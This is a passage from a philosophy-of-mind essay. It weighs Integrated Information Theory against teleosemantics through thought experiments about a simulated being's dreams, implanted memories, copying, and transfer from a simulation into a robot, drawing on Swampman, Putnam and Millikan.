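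Suppose engineers unplug the inhabitant's sensors for the night, and it dreams that it is standing in the rain. If the dream puts its brain into the same state as real rain did, IIT implies that the experience has the same meaning. Only the triggering coefficients differ, since the ring world now has no effect on W. This is a natural description of a vivid dream, but IIT then needs some further account of why the dreamer is mistaken and the perceiver isn't.

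On a teleosemantic view, W can still have the function of indicating rain while failing to perform it. (If activity during sleep has some other function, such as adjusting connections, W may not represent the weather at all.) The difficulty is that the dream's content then depends on events that may have happened before the dreamer existed. Two inhabitants with identical brains could have dreams that felt exactly alike but were about different things, because their ancestors had lived in different surroundings.

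The newcomer, which has existed for only a moment but seems to remember forty years in the ring, is a harder case. According to IIT, it has a complete experience from the start, and seeming to remember yesterday's lamp means the same to it as a real memory would. This seems right about how things are for the newcomer. But its present structure can't connect the apparent memory to one particular lamp, since there might be an identical lamp in another ring. Horgan and Tienson would accept this, because they think a thought can have content even if it fails to refer to anything.

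According to teleosemantics, what the newcomer's memories represent depends on how it got them. If its components fell into this arrangement by chance, the memories represent nothing, so they aren't even false. We then can't say that the newcomer is mistaken about its past, which is strange when it is sincerely describing its childhood. If the engineers wrote the memories deliberately, the memories may have contents, but only because the engineers meant them to. The newcomer could acquire contents of its own by learning which responses work. It is unclear how long this would take, and one of Schwitzgebel's two-hour simulations might be too short.

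Now suppose the engineers copy the inhabitant that really has lived for forty years. According to IIT, the copy's experiences have the same meanings as the original's if it has the same kind of components, connected in the same way and in the same state. A copy simulated on an ordinary computer would talk about the rain just as the original does, but according to IIT nothing would mean anything to it. A functionalist will see this implication as a reason to doubt the theory.

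Unlike Swampman, the copy didn't come about by chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no machine copied Swampman from Davidson. A child's heart has a function partly because it descends from hearts that pumped blood, and the copy's W similarly comes from a W that worked. A defender of teleosemantics can therefore argue that the copy inherits the original's contents. Its memories could even be about the lamp the original saw, although the copy would be wrong to think it had been there itself.

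But a being identical to the copy could also have come about by chance. The two would behave in the same way, and if consciousness depends on present structure, their experiences would feel the same. Yet the usual forms of teleosemantics imply that the copy has many beliefs and memories while the chance being has no beliefs at all. This is the Swampman problem again, but here we can't dismiss our reaction as a habit of confusing accidents with design, because we know which being came about by accident.

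Engineers often train a control system in a simulation and then install it in a robot. Suppose the inhabitant learns to avoid rain in the ring world, and the engineers then connect its brain to the cart that moves between eight real gardens. According to IIT, the move by itself doesn't change what its experiences mean, because its connections are the same. Its matching value will also stay the same if the gardens produce the same sequences of signals as the ring did, but will probably fall until the brain adapts if they produce patterns that its connections can't distinguish. But IIT doesn't determine whether the brain's thoughts were about rain made of bits and are now about water, so someone who accepts Putnam's argument will think the theory leaves out an important part of what the thoughts are about.

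The first day in the gardens is a problem for teleosemantics. W acquired its function in the ring world by indicating the rain variable. If W still represents that variable, it is wrong whenever real rain switches it on, even though the cart avoids the rain. Millikan's theory gives a better result if real rain drains the cart's battery, because W can then represent a drain on energy in both places.

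W might also represent real rain because the engineers were preparing the brain for the gardens. Nicholas Shea's version of teleosemantics allows states to get functions from design. But then W may have represented water all along and been wrong every time it switched on during training. If the engineers had never planned to use the cart, the same state in the same simulation would have been right. It is hard to believe that their plans could make this difference to what the inhabitant experienced.

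After enough time in the gardens, W could come to represent water. Some defenders of teleosemantics think a state's function depends on recent selection, which is why a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. If the brain keeps using W because it works in the gardens, W's function may gradually change, much as the reference of Ruth's word "rain" changed after her move. This wouldn't require any change in the brain's connections, so if IIT is right, real rain could feel to the inhabitant exactly as simulated rain did.
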